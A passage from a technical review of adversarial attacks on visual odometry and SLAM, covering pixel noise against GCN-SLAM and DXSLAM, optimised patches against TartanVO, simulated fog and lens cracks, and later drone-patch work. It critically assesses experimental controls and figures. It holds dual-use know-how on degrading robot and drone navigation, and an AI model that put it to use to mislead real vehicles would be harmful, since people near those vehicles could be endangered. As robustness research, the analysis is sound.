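The perturbation evidently drives the yaw estimate far from the true value without reliably reaching its target. If it reached the target in every frame, the estimated route would be roughly a mirror image of the true one. Instead, the plotted trajectories contain loops that the car never drove at $\epsilon=1$, and they no longer resemble the route at $\epsilon=2$ and $\epsilon=4$.

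The attempt to make the car appear to reverse fell well short. Chawla and colleagues plot translation errors of about 0.3 metres per frame pair or less for the untargeted attack at $\epsilon=16$, which puts the clean error at roughly 0.1 metres and double that at about 0.2 metres. KITTI's camera takes ten images a second, so a car at 36 kilometres an hour moves one metre between frames, and a fully reversed estimate would be wrong by two metres. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the cars in the training footage hardly ever reverse, so the network has little basis for estimating backward motion. The trajectory still drifted and lost its shape at the higher attack strengths, because the rotation error had tripled.

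The study does not report ATE or endpoint error. Its per-frame RPE is a poor guide to drift, so the evidence for drift is the plotted trajectories, which the team aligned at the starting point.

### Depth networks and other architectures

An attacker who has only one of SC-Depth's two networks gains little against the other, even though the two learn together from the same loss. Chawla and colleagues fed images from the three targeted pose attacks at $\epsilon=4$ to the depth network, and its error rose by 3 to 4%. They also computed perturbations that push the depth network towards a flipped depth map, and these raised the pose network's error by at most 4%. The two kinds of perturbation also look different.

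Perturbations carried over better between pose networks. The team tested the images perturbed for SC-Depth on two other models. G2S has a similar convolutional design but learns scale from satellite positioning data during training, while MT-SfMLearner uses a transformer instead. The targeted perturbations increased drift in both models but left the general shape of the route intact. The untargeted ones had no such effect.

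Both kinds of perturbation had the same limit of four brightness levels. If any pixel noise of that size were enough to disturb G2S and MT-SfMLearner, the untargeted images would have disturbed them too. The untargeted attack is therefore a rough control, and it suggests that the extra drift came from the pattern of the noise. The team gives only trajectories for the transfer test, with no error figures.

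### Noise from an image classifier

Later work moved from isolated pose networks to a complete SLAM system. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on GCN-SLAM. Tang, Ericson and colleagues (2019) built this system in *GCNv2* by replacing the ORB features in ORB-SLAM2 with learned ones. The GCNv2 network finds the features and computes their descriptors in the same format as ORB's, so much of ORB-SLAM2 can work with them unchanged. GCN-SLAM uses a camera that supplies depth as well as colour.

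Tang and colleagues also removed ORB-SLAM2's velocity-based first guess at the pose, because they wanted to test their features without help from other heuristics. GCN-SLAM always matches the frame against the latest keyframe, which ORB-SLAM2 does only when the guess fails. GCN-SLAM therefore has one fewer way to keep tracking when matches become scarce. It still uses loop closure.

Gkeka and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about GCNv2. For each colour frame, they computed an FGSM perturbation against InceptionResNetV2, a network that names the objects in photographs, and passed the altered frame to GCN-SLAM. The perturbation would make the classifier more likely to name the wrong object, and its calculation does not involve features, matches or poses.

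The tests used five recordings from the TUM collection of handheld indoor footage, with noise strengths from 0.005 to 0.30. If these are fractions of the full brightness range, 0.005 is about one level out of 255, 0.05 is 13 levels and 0.30 is 77. The perturbations in the targeted attacks on SC-Depth stayed at or below 0.016 on this scale. The table shows the ATE in metres when every frame has noise, followed by the share of frames for which GCN-SLAM produced no pose.

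| Recording | Clean | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 (0%) | 0.26 (0%) | 0.30 (75.7%) | 0.39 (75.8%) | 0.50 (75.8%) | 0.72 (76.6%) |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 (14.0%) | 0.33 (14.2%) | 0.35 (14.7%) | 0.47 (26.8%) | 0.56 (31.9%) | 0.67 (45.2%) |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 (0%) | 0.02 (0%) | 0.03 (0%) | 0.04 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 (0.2%) | 0.04 (0.2%) | 0.06 (0%) | 0.07 (0.6%) | 0.07 (0%) | 0.97 (96.0%) |
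| fr1_room | 0.16 (0%) | 0.21 (0%) | 0.52 (0%) | 0.63 (38.5%) | 0.63 (38.9%) | 0.67 (39.1%) |

With the weakest noise, the system works almost as well as on clean footage. With strong noise, the error rises on every recording, and the system loses a large share of the frames on four of the five. Gkeka and colleagues say the two desk recordings resist the noise because the camera movements are small and many objects are in view.

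### Tracking loss inside the ATE

The ATE column reflects both inaccurate poses and missing ones. When GCN-SLAM has no pose for a frame, Gkeka and colleagues assign it the last pose the system produced. The estimated position then stays fixed while the real camera moves, and the distance between them counts as trajectory error.

Suppose a camera travels 20 metres in a straight line at constant speed, and the system tracks it perfectly for 10 metres and then loses it for good. The error is zero in the first half and grows steadily to 10 metres in the second. Without any alignment, the root mean square error over the whole run is

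$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10^2}{3}}\approx 4.1\ \text{m},$$

although the system never produced a wrong pose. The result depends on where the camera goes after the loss. If it stays near the spot where tracking stopped, the same failure adds very little.

The table contains both cases. In fr1_360, the camera mostly rotates inside a room. Raising the noise strength from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the system lose three quarters of its frames, but the ATE rises by only 4 centimetres. In fr1_desk2, the system loses 96% of the frames at a strength of 0.30 and the ATE rises to 0.97 metres, which must largely reflect how far the real camera moved from the place where the estimate froze.

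The rule also affects the clean baseline. Tang and colleagues measured an ATE of 0.021 metres for GCN-SLAM on fr1_floor, but Gkeka and colleagues measured 0.33 metres with 14% of the frames missing. On fr1_desk, where the system lost no frames, the two teams roughly agree, at 0.031 and 0.02 metres. The frozen poses probably explain much of the gap on fr1_floor, though the teams may also have aligned the trajectories differently.

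Drift shows up clearly only where the system kept tracking. In fr1_desk it never lost a frame, and the error grew from 2 to 14 centimetres at the highest noise strength. The strongest evidence of drift in the study comes from fr1_room at strength 0.05, where the error grew from 16 to 52 centimetres, again without a lost frame. The camera in that recording circles an office and returns to where it began, so the noise may have prevented a loop closure that would have corrected the trajectory. Gkeka and colleagues don't report whether the loop closed. At strengths of 0.10 and above, the fr1_room errors, including the 63 centimetres at 0.15, combine drift with a long frozen stretch.

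The share of lost frames also varies less with the noise level than it appears to. In fr1_room it stays between 38.5% and 39.1% while the noise triples, and at 0.10 the lost frames are the last 521 of the recording. In fr1_360 it stays between 75.7% and 76.6% over a sixfold increase in noise. Tracking apparently fails at one difficult moment in each recording and doesn't recover for a long time. If so, the headline figure of 76% reflects how early that moment comes in fr1_360 and is a poor measure of how damaging the noise is in the other frames.

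### Attacking only some frames or regions

An attack that alters fewer frames would be harder to notice. Gkeka and colleagues first added noise of strength 0.10 at regular intervals, from every second frame to every seventh. The noise had no effect on fr1_360 or fr1_floor at any interval. On fr1_desk2, the system failed badly with noise in every second or every third frame, although it had worked well with noise in every frame. The team attributes these erratic results to how the noise interacts with the system's selection of frames for matching.

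In a further test, the attacker added noise only after slow frames. When GCN-SLAM takes longer than its recent average to process a frame, it is probably having trouble finding a pose, so the attacker adds noise to the next one. On fr1_room at 0.10, this altered 39% of the frames and produced an ATE of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 metres when every frame had noise. An attacker would need to observe the system's processing times as well as have access to the video feed.

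The system lost 38.3% of the frames under the timed attack and 38.5% under the full attack, so both runs probably ended with nearly the same frozen stretch, which would explain their similar ATE values. In the timed run, the error climbs noticeably after frame 880, some time after the attacked stretches, and Gkeka and colleagues interpret this as a delayed, cumulative effect. But if the lost frames are again the last ones, tracking stopped at about frame 835, and the error would be expected to climb a second or two later as the real camera moved away from the frozen estimate. On fr1_360, the system lost no frames under timed noise of the same strength.

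The third variant puts noise only inside the rectangles where YOLOv4, an object detector, finds something. On fr1_room the rectangles appear in 88% of the frames and cover about a quarter of the pixels in each. At a noise strength of 0.05, the system lost 37.4% of the frames, but it lost none when noise of the same strength covered the whole image.

In some results for this variant, more noise did less damage. On fr1_360 the system lost 75.8% of the frames at 0.15 and none at 0.30. On fr1_desk2 it lost 91.9% at 0.005, none at 0.05 or 0.10, and 95.6% at 0.30. Noise at 0.005 changes less than a third of the image by about one brightness level, so it is unlikely to have caused near-total failure when ten times as much noise caused no loss. Chance is a better explanation, because such programs can vary a lot between runs on identical images. The system may barely keep track of a fast camera movement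 in one run and lose track in the next. Gkeka and colleagues give one value per setting and no spread, so readers can't tell which of the smaller differences in their results are real.

### Whether the noise needed to be adversarial

In FGSM, the gradient determines only whether each pixel goes up or down by $\epsilon$, so an experimenter can produce noise of the same size by choosing each direction at random. Gkeka and colleagues report no test with such noise, so their results don't separate the effect of the classifier's gradient from the effect of a noisy image.

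Several of their observations suggest that the gradient contributed little. They repeated the attack with two other classifiers, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, and found strikingly similar results. Their explanation of the damage would also apply to random noise. The noise adds texture to plain surfaces, the detector places features there, and those features have no true counterpart in the next image because the noise differs from frame to frame. When they used PGD to push the classifier towards a chosen label, the attack was weaker if every frame had the same label than if the labels varied at random. Variation between frames therefore seems to matter more than fooling the classifier.

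On the other hand, gradient noise has more spatial structure than coin-toss noise, so it could plausibly survive the blurring inside a feature network better. This would need to be measured.

The nearest available comparison comes from tests of other systems. In *Scalable Benchmarking and Robust Learning for Noise-Free Ego-Motion and 3D Reconstruction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rendered video from eight indoor scenes and added four kinds of ordinary sensor noise, with no attacker involved and three runs per scene. ORB-SLAM3 suffered severe tracking loss when the images were corrupted, while systems that align whole images against a learned map mostly held up. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in *From Perfect to Noisy World Simulation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gaussian noise raised the ATE of one of these systems, CO-SLAM, from 9.0 to 12.5 millimetres. GO-SLAM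 with a single camera and no depth was more fragile, with its error rising from 4 to 78 millimetres.

GCN-SLAM lies between these groups because it feeds learned features into ORB-SLAM2's matching and map. The comparison makes a large response to random noise plausible but doesn't prove it. Gkeka and colleagues showed that pixel noise from about 0.05 upwards can break GCN-SLAM, but it is still unknown whether crafted noise breaks it at a lower level than random noise does.

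When the noise was small, knowledge of the target mattered more. Noise of one brightness level, computed from SC-Depth's own gradients, increased its rotation error about fivefold. Noise of similar size, computed to fool an image classifier and applied to whole frames, left GCN-SLAM close to its clean performance. Part of this difference may come from the systems' designs, since GCN-SLAM, unlike SC-Depth, has outlier rejection and a map.

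### Depth images and a second SLAM system

Gkeka and colleagues also applied their noise to the depth images. GCN-SLAM then produced no poses, whether or not the colour images were also noisy. The system uses depth to place each feature in space and matches later frames against those points, so false depths damage the map from the first frame. If a depth image covers a range of ten metres, a change of 5% of that range moves a point by half a metre. The team doesn't state the noise strengths for this test, so the result gives little indication of how much depth noise the system can tolerate.

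Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary depth noise also significantly affected every dense system they tested, while missing depth values did little harm. Noise does more harm because the software uses wrong values as measurements, whereas it leaves missing values out of the calculation.

Gkeka and colleagues also tested a second system, DXSLAM. *DXSLAM* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020) keeps most of ORB-SLAM2's structure but takes its features from a network called HF-Net, which also computes a summary of the whole image. When tracking fails, DXSLAM uses these summaries to find similar earlier views. In its designers' tests, it recovered its position in low light, where ORB-SLAM2 scored zero. The table gives the share of frames that DXSLAM lost under classifier noise.

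| Noise strength | fr1_360 | fr1_floor | fr1_desk | fr1_room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 12.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.005 | 9.7% | 13.4% | 52.0% | 61.4% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 35.6% | 68.9% | 15.8% |
| 0.10 | 98.5% | 39.9% | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| 0.15 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| 0.30 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Two of the clean runs already lost more than half their frames, and the team left out fr1_desk2 because DXSLAM lost 98% of it without any noise. DXSLAM also did much better on fr1_room with noise of 0.05 than with none. The baseline is so unstable that only the large effects stand out: the collapse on fr1_360 at 0.05, the near-total loss on three recordings from 0.10, and the loss of most of fr1_floor from 0.15.

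Gkeka and colleagues attacked both GCN-SLAM and DXSLAM with noise computed on a classifier, so the noise was no more specific to one system than to the other. They describe its effect on DXSLAM as perturbations for GCN-SLAM carrying over to another model, but the harm to both systems is consistent with strong pixel noise degrading feature matching in general.

### Fog, rain and cracked lenses

In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) built software that adds the effects of bad weather and damaged lenses to existing recordings, and used it to test seven SLAM systems. They use "adversarial" to mean adverse conditions, not changes chosen by an attacker. Where possible, they specify severity in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility. They report averages over three runs.

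Simulated rain alone did modest harm to ORB-SLAM3. On 200 frames of KITTI sequence 07, with a stereo camera, its absolute trajectory error (ATE) rose from 0.133 to 0.174 metres in the most severe setting, 200 millimetres of rain an hour. Adding strong motion blur raised it to 0.362 metres. Night combined with fog did far more harm when visibility was low. The ATE was 0.208 metres at 50 metres of visibility but about 30 metres at 20 metres of visibility, and at 10 metres of visibility the system failed to track.

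To find the point of failure, Hefny and colleagues set an ATE limit of 1.5 metres and repeatedly halved the range of visibilities that contained it. After eight trials they had narrowed it to between 24 metres, where the error was 0.304 metres, and 21 metres, where the error was 28.255 metres, about 93 times as large.

The change in the image across that gap is small. The software models fog by mixing the clear image $J$ with a uniform haze $A$, according to the distance $d$ of each pixel:

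$$I=J\tau+A(1-\tau),\qquad \tau=e^{-3.912\,d/V}.$$

At a distance equal to the visibility $V$, 2% of the original contrast remains. An object 10 metres away keeps 20% of its contrast when the visibility is 24 metres and 16% when it is 21 metres. With a fixed detection threshold, such a small loss of contrast can cause a large loss of features. The result applies to fog at night, since the team didn't test fog alone. They also made the night scenes with a network that converts each frame separately, which can cause flicker that wouldn't occur on a real night.

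In the foggy run at 21 metres, ORB-SLAM3 kept producing poses, unlike GCN-SLAM in many of its failures. Within 200 frames, or about 20 seconds of driving, those poses were wrong by tens of metres. For a vehicle that steers by its estimated pose, an error this large is more dangerous than a missing pose, because the software gets no obvious signal to stop.

On fr1_xyz, a handheld TUM recording like Gkeka and colleagues' fr1_desk, a simulated lens crack raised ORB-SLAM3's ATE from 0.010 to 0.171 metres. In their tests on fr1_desk, the strongest classifier noise raised GCN-SLAM's error from 0.02 to 0.14 metres. The recordings and systems differ, so these figures don't show which cause is worse, but an ordinary fault can produce errors of the size that researchers report for an attack. The crack barely affected DROID-SLAM, a learned system, though its error on the clean recording was already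 0.114 metres.

Learned features are not inherently weaker than hand-designed ones. Hefny and colleagues measured how many frames, on average, a feature could be tracked through rain. ORB features lasted about eight frames in rain of up to 50 millimetres an hour, but matching failed completely at 200 millimetres an hour. SuperPoint, a learned detector whose design HF-Net largely shares, declined from 7.9 to 5.2 frames but kept working.

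Because tracking fails abruptly under both fog and classifier noise, results at a few fixed strengths are hard to interpret. GCN-SLAM's tracking on fr1_360 fails at a strength somewhere between 0.005 and 0.05, a tenfold range. The halving search could narrow that range, and running it several times each with classifier noise and coin-toss noise would supply the missing control. If crafting the noise makes a difference, tracking should fail at a lower strength with classifier noise than with coin-toss noise.

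## A printed patch against a learned odometry model

In 2022, Nemcovsky and colleagues tested an attack that changes the scene instead of the video feed. They used a flat patterned board that stays in place while a drone flies towards it. The same pattern has to work in every frame, although the camera sees it from a new position each time. As a control, the team also tested boards with random patterns. The tests of noise attacks on GCN-SLAM had no control of this kind.

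Nobody printed the patches, although the paper's title calls them physical. The simulated flights used a rendered board, and software added the pattern to the recordings of a real drone after the flight.

### The model under attack

*TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) describes the target, a learned odometry model made of two networks. A matching network called PWC-Net estimates the optical flow between two consecutive images. A pose network takes this flow, along with the camera's focal length and image centre, and outputs a rotation and a translation. Including the camera's parameters lets one trained model work with different cameras.

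TartanVO was trained on more than 400,000 frames of rendered video from simulated scenes and needed no further training for real footage. On four KITTI recordings, it drifted by 5.48% of the distance and 3.05° per 100 metres, averaged over stretches of 100 to 800 metres. ORB-SLAM, with the same single camera, drifted by 12.16% and 0.3°. The translation figures make TartanVO look more accurate than it is, because Wang and colleagues took the scale of its motions from the ground truth. Its heading drift was ten times that of ORB-SLAM, and heading errors are the most damaging kind over a long route.

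TartanVO uses only two frames at a time. It has no map, no loop closure and no separate step that discards inconsistent matches, so no later step corrects a bad estimate. It also produces a motion estimate for every image pair, however poor the images, so an attack can cause wrong poses but not tracking loss. On 16 difficult simulated recordings with fog, changing light and fast movement, TartanVO completed every route, while ORB-SLAM failed on nine, meaning that even the best of its five runs tracked less than 80% of the route.

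Because a single camera can't measure distance, Wang and colleagues trained the model to estimate the direction of travel but not the length of each step. Nemcovsky and colleagues supplied the true length of every step during their attacks. They argue that an autonomous vehicle can usually estimate this length well enough from its speed.

### Painting the board into a frame

To optimize the pattern, the attacker has to know how each frame would look with any pattern on the board. Rendering the scene again after every change would take too long, so Nemcovsky and colleagues separated the geometry from the lighting and computed both in advance.

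The geometry is a homography, the mapping between a flat surface and its image in a camera. A point $(X,Y)$ on the board appears at pixel $(u,v)$ according to

$$s\begin{pmatrix}u\\ v\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=M_t\begin{pmatrix}X\\ Y\\ 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the 3×3 matrix $M_t$ depends on the lens and on the camera's pose relative to the board at frame $t$, and $s$ is a factor that divides out. Four points with known positions are enough to determine $M_t$. Let $H_t(P)$ be the pattern $P$ after this warp.

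For the lighting, the team prepared two versions of each frame, $I_t^0$ with a completely black board and $I_t^1$ with a completely white one. Any other pattern gives a frame between the two:

$$I_t^P=H_t(P)\odot\left(I_t^1-I_t^0\right)+I_t^0,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 0.1 with the black board and 0.7 with the white one, a mid-grey spot gives 0.4. In a shadow the two versions are closer together, so the pattern has less contrast there. Outside the board they are identical and the frame doesn't change. The formula assumes that pixel values rise in proportion to the light the board reflects. A real camera, with its automatic exposure and colour processing, only approximates this.

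Both steps are differentiable, so the attacker can trace an error in the final position back through the motions, the networks and the frames to each spot on the board. The attacker optimizes the pattern with 100 steps of PGD. The pattern can take any colour the board can show, so there is no limit $\epsilon$ on how far a pixel may change, and the resulting patches are conspicuous.

This is a stricter test than the attack on SC-Depth, because each frame has only one appearance and a bright spot stays in the same place on the board for the whole flight.

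### Three losses over a whole flight

Nemcovsky and colleagues report the endpoint loss $L_{\mathrm{end}}$, but their patches come from optimizing two smoother versions. One is $L_{\mathrm{part}}$, the sum over partial trajectories that begin at frame 0. The other, $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$, also includes partial trajectories that begin later. Let $L(i,j)$ be the distance between the estimated and the true position at frame $j$ when both trajectories start from the same pose at frame $i$. For a flight of $n$ motions,

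$$L_{\mathrm{mean}}=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-l+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n-l}L(i,i+l).$$

The paper calls $L_{\mathrm{part}}$ the RMS loss and $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ the mean partial RMS loss, although neither is a root mean square over the frames. The reported errors are endpoint distances without alignment, so readers can't compare them with an ATE.

The two smoother losses differ in how much they depend on the start of the flight. Every partial trajectory in $L_{\mathrm{part}}$ includes the first motion. A simulated flight has 60 frames and 59 motions, and $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ averages over all 30 partial trajectories that are 30 motions long, only one of which includes the first motion. A pattern that exploits the opening view of one flight therefore gains less under $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$, which favors patterns that disturb the estimate from any point in the flight.

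At each step, the software updates the pattern using the gradient of a training loss, then scores the result with a scoring loss and keeps the best pattern so far. Each loss can be either $L_{\mathrm{part}}$ or $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$, which gives four combinations. Training on $L_{\mathrm{part}}$ worked best for flights used in the optimization. As Nemcovsky and colleagues had expected, training on $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ worked best for unseen flights, both simulated and real. Scoring with $L_{\mathrm{part}}$ was slightly better on unseen simulated flights and made almost no difference on unseen real ones.

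### One hundred simulated flights

The simulated scene is a city street, chosen because satellite positioning works poorly between buildings. The board is a 30-metre square on the side of a building. The drone starts at one of ten points about 50 metres away and flies roughly 10 metres in two seconds, turning slightly on the way. It makes ten flights from each point, for a total of 100. The board covers 22.2% of the image on average.

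Nemcovsky and colleagues optimized a separate patch for each flight and a universal patch for many flights together. To test the universal patch on unseen flights, they held out all the flights from one starting point, used those from another to choose the best pattern, and trained on those from the remaining eight. They repeated this ten times, holding out each starting point once.

The table gives the endpoint error as a share of the distance travelled. The clean values are calculated from the ratios stated in the paper. The real recordings and the test in which the drone steers by its own estimate are included for comparison.

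| Test | Clean | With patch | Ratio | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, patch made for one flight | 26% | 103% | 3.99 | 7.7 m over 10 m |
| Simulated, universal patch, seen flights | 26% | 80% | 3.11 | 5.4 m over 10 m |
| Simulated, universal patch, unseen flights | 26% | 61% | 2.37 | 3.5 m over 10 m |
| Simulated, closed loop | 63% | 71% | 1.12 | 3.4 m over 45 m |
| Real, patch made for one flight | 15% | 34% | 2.31 | 0.30 m over 1.56 m |
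| Real, universal patch, seen flights | 15% | 22% | 1.50 | 0.11 m over 1.56 m |
| Real, universal patch, unseen flights | 15% | 19% | 1.28 | 0.06 m over 1.56 m |

An error of 103% doesn't mean that the model misjudged how far the drone had flown, because it had the true length of each step. If the estimated route is about as straight as the true one, the two have the same length and differ only in direction. An angle $\theta$ between them then gives an endpoint error, as a share of the distance, of

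$$d=2\sin\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

The clean error of 26% corresponds to a route about 15° off, 61% to 35° and 103% to 62°. The largest possible error is 200%, for a route in exactly the opposite direction.

TartanVO can misjudge the direction of a step or the camera's rotation, and either error moves the endpoint. Only a rotation error would keep adding to the drift once the board was out of sight. The lasting effect is unknown because the flights end with the board still in view and the team does not report figures for rotation error.

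The "unseen" flights are also similar to the ones used to optimize the patch, because they approach the same board on the same building from slightly different angles. The ten starting points lie on a ring with a radius of about 9 metres, so neighbouring ones are about 5.5 metres apart. The test shows that the attacker doesn't need to know the drone's exact route, but it doesn't show that a patch optimized in one street would work in another.

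### Why the clean error is so high

An error of 26% is poor for any odometry system, and several times TartanVO's drift on KITTI. One likely reason is that the image changes little between frames, because the drone moves only 17 centimetres per frame. For a camera facing the board from 50 metres, that shifts the board's left and right edges by about 0.4 pixels, whereas a turn of 0.1° moves the whole image by about 0.7 pixels. Nearer parts of the street shift more, but the model still has to use very small shifts to separate the direction of travel from small rotations. A pattern that distorts the estimated flow by a fraction of a pixel could therefore change the model's motion estimate a lot.

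Also, the clean baseline is a street scene with a black board that fills more than a fifth of the image and gives the matching network nothing to match. Replacing the black with white or random patterns slightly reduced the error, so the ratios in the table would be a little larger with either of those as the baseline.

The most informative control was a shuffled version of the best universal patch, with the same colours in a random arrangement. It also left the error slightly below the black-board value. Nemcovsky and colleagues conclude that the pattern's structure, rather than its colours, affects TartanVO. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any busy, colourful board would have had the same effect as the patch.

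The shuffled control doesn't rule out the possibility that an ordinary pattern could do as much harm. Shuffling breaks a picture into fine grain, which largely blurs to an even tone at a distance. An advertisement has large shapes and strong edges, as an optimized patch may, but the team didn't test one. A mirrored copy of the optimized patch would be another good control, because it would keep the size of the shapes and the sharpness of the edges. If the mirrored patch did as much harm, coarse texture in general would be a better explanation than a pattern fitted to the network.

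It is also unclear which of TartanVO's two networks fails. The patch must cause either large errors in the estimated flow or small ones that the pose network handles badly. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) tested patches against several flow networks and found that encoder-decoder designs suffered significantly. Classical methods and networks that process an image pyramid from coarse to fine were more robust. PWC-Net, TartanVO's flow network, uses such a pyramid. The patch against TartanVO may have overcome that robustness through its size, or the pose network may be the weaker part. An experimenter could find out by replacing the estimated flow inside the board with the true flow and checking whether the error disappears.

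### The effect of patch size

A 30-metre square is about as tall as a ten-storey building. Nemcovsky and colleagues repeated the test on unseen flights, using smaller patterns in the centre of the same board and leaving the margin black.

| Side of the patch | Mean share of the image | Error after 10 m | Ratio to clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22.2% | 61% | 2.37 |
| 22.5 m | 10.2% | 48% | 1.84 |
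| 18.75 m | 7.5% | 31% | 1.20 |

The largest patch adds 35 percentage points to the error. The medium patch adds 22, though it covers less than half as much of the image, and the smallest adds only 5. From the medium patch to the smallest, the effect drops much more steeply than the area, which suggests that a patch of this kind needs to cover roughly a tenth of the view to do serious harm. Three sizes on one building are too few to place the threshold precisely.

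The share of the image that a board fills matters more than its size in metres. A 3-metre board 5 metres away fills the same share as the 30-metre board at 50 metres. If the rest of the scene were also shrunk tenfold, a drone flying one metre towards the small board in two seconds would record the same views as one flying ten metres towards the large board in the same time. But a drone passes a nearby board quickly, so the small board fills that much of the image for only a short stretch of the route, while a large, distant board can stay in view for much longer.

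### When the drone steers by its own estimate

In the closed-loop test, the drone flies towards a target near the board. At each step, a simple path-following program calculates the next movement from the position that TartanVO estimates, and the renderer then produces the view from the drone's new location. The test consists of ten 45-metre flights, one from each starting point. It reuses the patches optimized earlier on 10-metre flights, without adjusting them.

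The best patch produced an error of 71% of the distance, or 32 metres. With the black board, the error was already 63%, or about 28 metres. A navigation system that is 28 metres wrong after 45 metres is useless even without an attack, so the test can't show that a patch makes safe navigation unsafe.

The black board probably causes part of the high baseline. A 30-metre board fills the view of a camera facing it from less than about 18 metres, so a drone on the correct course to a target near the board would have only a uniformly black surface in view for roughly the last 13 metres. That surface contains no information about the drone's motion. A patterned surface should help, yet the optimized patterns still made the error worse, so the ratio of 1.12 may understate the effect of the pattern itself. The paper gives no closed-loop results for a white board, a random pattern or a plain building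 wall, any of which would have been a more useful comparison.

Nemcovsky and colleagues warn that such a patch could push an autonomous system onto a collision course. The closed-loop figures measure the gap between estimated and true trajectories, and the team doesn't report how close the drones came to their targets or whether any would have hit the building. The losses also reward error in any direction, so an attacker who used them couldn't choose where the drone went.

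Because TartanVO was given the true step length, the patch could not cause scale drift. A system that relied on the camera for scale might do worse than TartanVO did here. But a drone that knows its speed at every moment probably also carries a gyroscope, which would expose many false rotations. The simulated drone took its rotation entirely from the camera.

### Recordings from a real drone

For the real data, the team flew a small DJI Tello drone towards a flat screen at the edge of an indoor arena, while a motion capture system recorded its true pose. They discarded flights with gaps in the camera pose or screen position, which left 48. Each flight was 45 frames long, and the average distance flown was about 1.56 metres. The flights began 7.2 metres from the screen, at horizontal angles of up to 8.5° to either side.

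The software located the screen in each frame using four printed markers. Nemcovsky and colleagues also used the markers' dark and light areas to estimate how the screen would look in black and in white, adjusting for uneven light across it. With the homography and these two estimated versions of each frame, they could insert any pattern into the recordings.

The results follow the same order as in simulation, but the effects are much smaller. A patch made for one flight raised the error from 15% to 34%. The universal patch raised it to 19% on unseen flights, adding about 6 centimetres to an error of 23 centimetres. White and random boards again gave slightly less error than black. The paper plots the spread between flights but doesn't test whether the 6-centimetre increase could be due to chance.

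Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to the smaller patch, which covered 8.8% of the image on average. That fits the simulated results, where a universal patch multiplied the error on unseen flights by 1.20 at 7.5% coverage and by 1.84 at 10.2%. However, the arena measurements are not quite consistent. From 7.2 metres, the 1.92 by 1.24 metre screen would fill only about 2% of the camera's stated 82.6° field of view, but the lowest coverage the paper reports is 6.8%. The camera may have had a narrower view in practice, in which case the coverage figure is more reliable, since the team could measure it directly in the images.

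The recordings test the model on real backgrounds and drone movement but not on a real patch, because software inserted the pattern afterwards. Printing, the room's lighting, the lens and the drone's video link could each blur a printed pattern or change its colours, but none of them affected the inserted one. The measured effect is therefore probably closer to an upper limit for this pattern and screen size than to what a printed copy would achieve.

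### Later work

Nemcovsky and colleagues released their code, but no independent team appears to have published a replication or its own test of a printed patch against TartanVO. Hefny and colleagues' 2026 test software would suit a replication because it keeps recordings, perturbations and SLAM programs separate, so researchers can add a new perturbation without rebuilding the rest.

The board had a fixed position in the 2022 experiments, but the researchers expected a better position to increase the error, and they went on to study where a patch should go. Technion's *Patch adversarial attacks with optimized location* (2024) outlines a student project, supervised by Nemcovsky, to optimize a patch's position together with its pattern. *Sparse Patches Adversarial Attacks via Extrapolating Point-Wise Information* (Nemcovsky, Mendelson and Baskin, 2024) extends this to several patches at once.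 Its method starts with a perturbation of the whole image and trims it point by point until only the required number of patches is left. The paper presents this as a general technique for attacking neural networks and reports no new result on odometry.

Two papers on drones address the attacker's lack of control over the outcome. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) cites the odometry attack, but aims to produce a chosen false output rather than as much error as possible. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) continues that work by optimizing several patches and positions together. It credits Nemcovsky and colleagues with accounting for image sequences and different viewing angles, which earlier attacks on drone networks had not done. Both papers attack networks that control a drone's behaviour, so their results provide little evidence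 about drift in an odometry estimate.

*DAP*, a 2025 poster by Zhang and Mori, extended patches to feature-based odometry. The patch's content moves in a fixed direction, so its features shift in a way that doesn't match the camera's motion. Zhang and Mori report serious deviations in simulation but give no numbers. A moving image needs a display or a projector, so this attack loses the main practical advantage of a printed sheet.

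The best evidence that a printed pattern can work outdoors comes from target tracking. Tom's Hardware reports a field demonstration in which researchers opened an umbrella printed with a pattern in front of drones that were following a person. The pattern drew in three commercial models, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and it worked from several angles and while moving. Because these drones were adjusting their distance to the target, a false target size could pull one closer within seconds, whereas an odometry attack has to bias a long series of small motion estimates in the same direction.

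Tests on real robots don't necessarily include a physical pattern either. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) describes outdoor tests with a ground robot and a drone on six routes. Each robot found its position by matching live camera frames against 500 stored images, and the attack increased the position error, measured against satellite positioning. The researchers computed the perturbations in advance on a separate computer and inserted them into the robot's software once a second. Matching against stored images also differs from odometry because each match gives a fresh position, so an error in one need not carry over to the next.

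## Repetitive roadside texture against feature-based SLAM

The attacks on SC-Depth and TartanVO used gradients from neural networks. ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 contain no neural network and offer no usable gradient, but an attacker can find a weakness in their matching step by studying the design. If many marks in a scene look the same, the software can't determine which mark in one image corresponds to which in the next. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) exploited this weakness with an attack called AoR. They tested it on edited recordings and with physical posters, using a car and a wheeled robot.

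### Strong corners that all look alike

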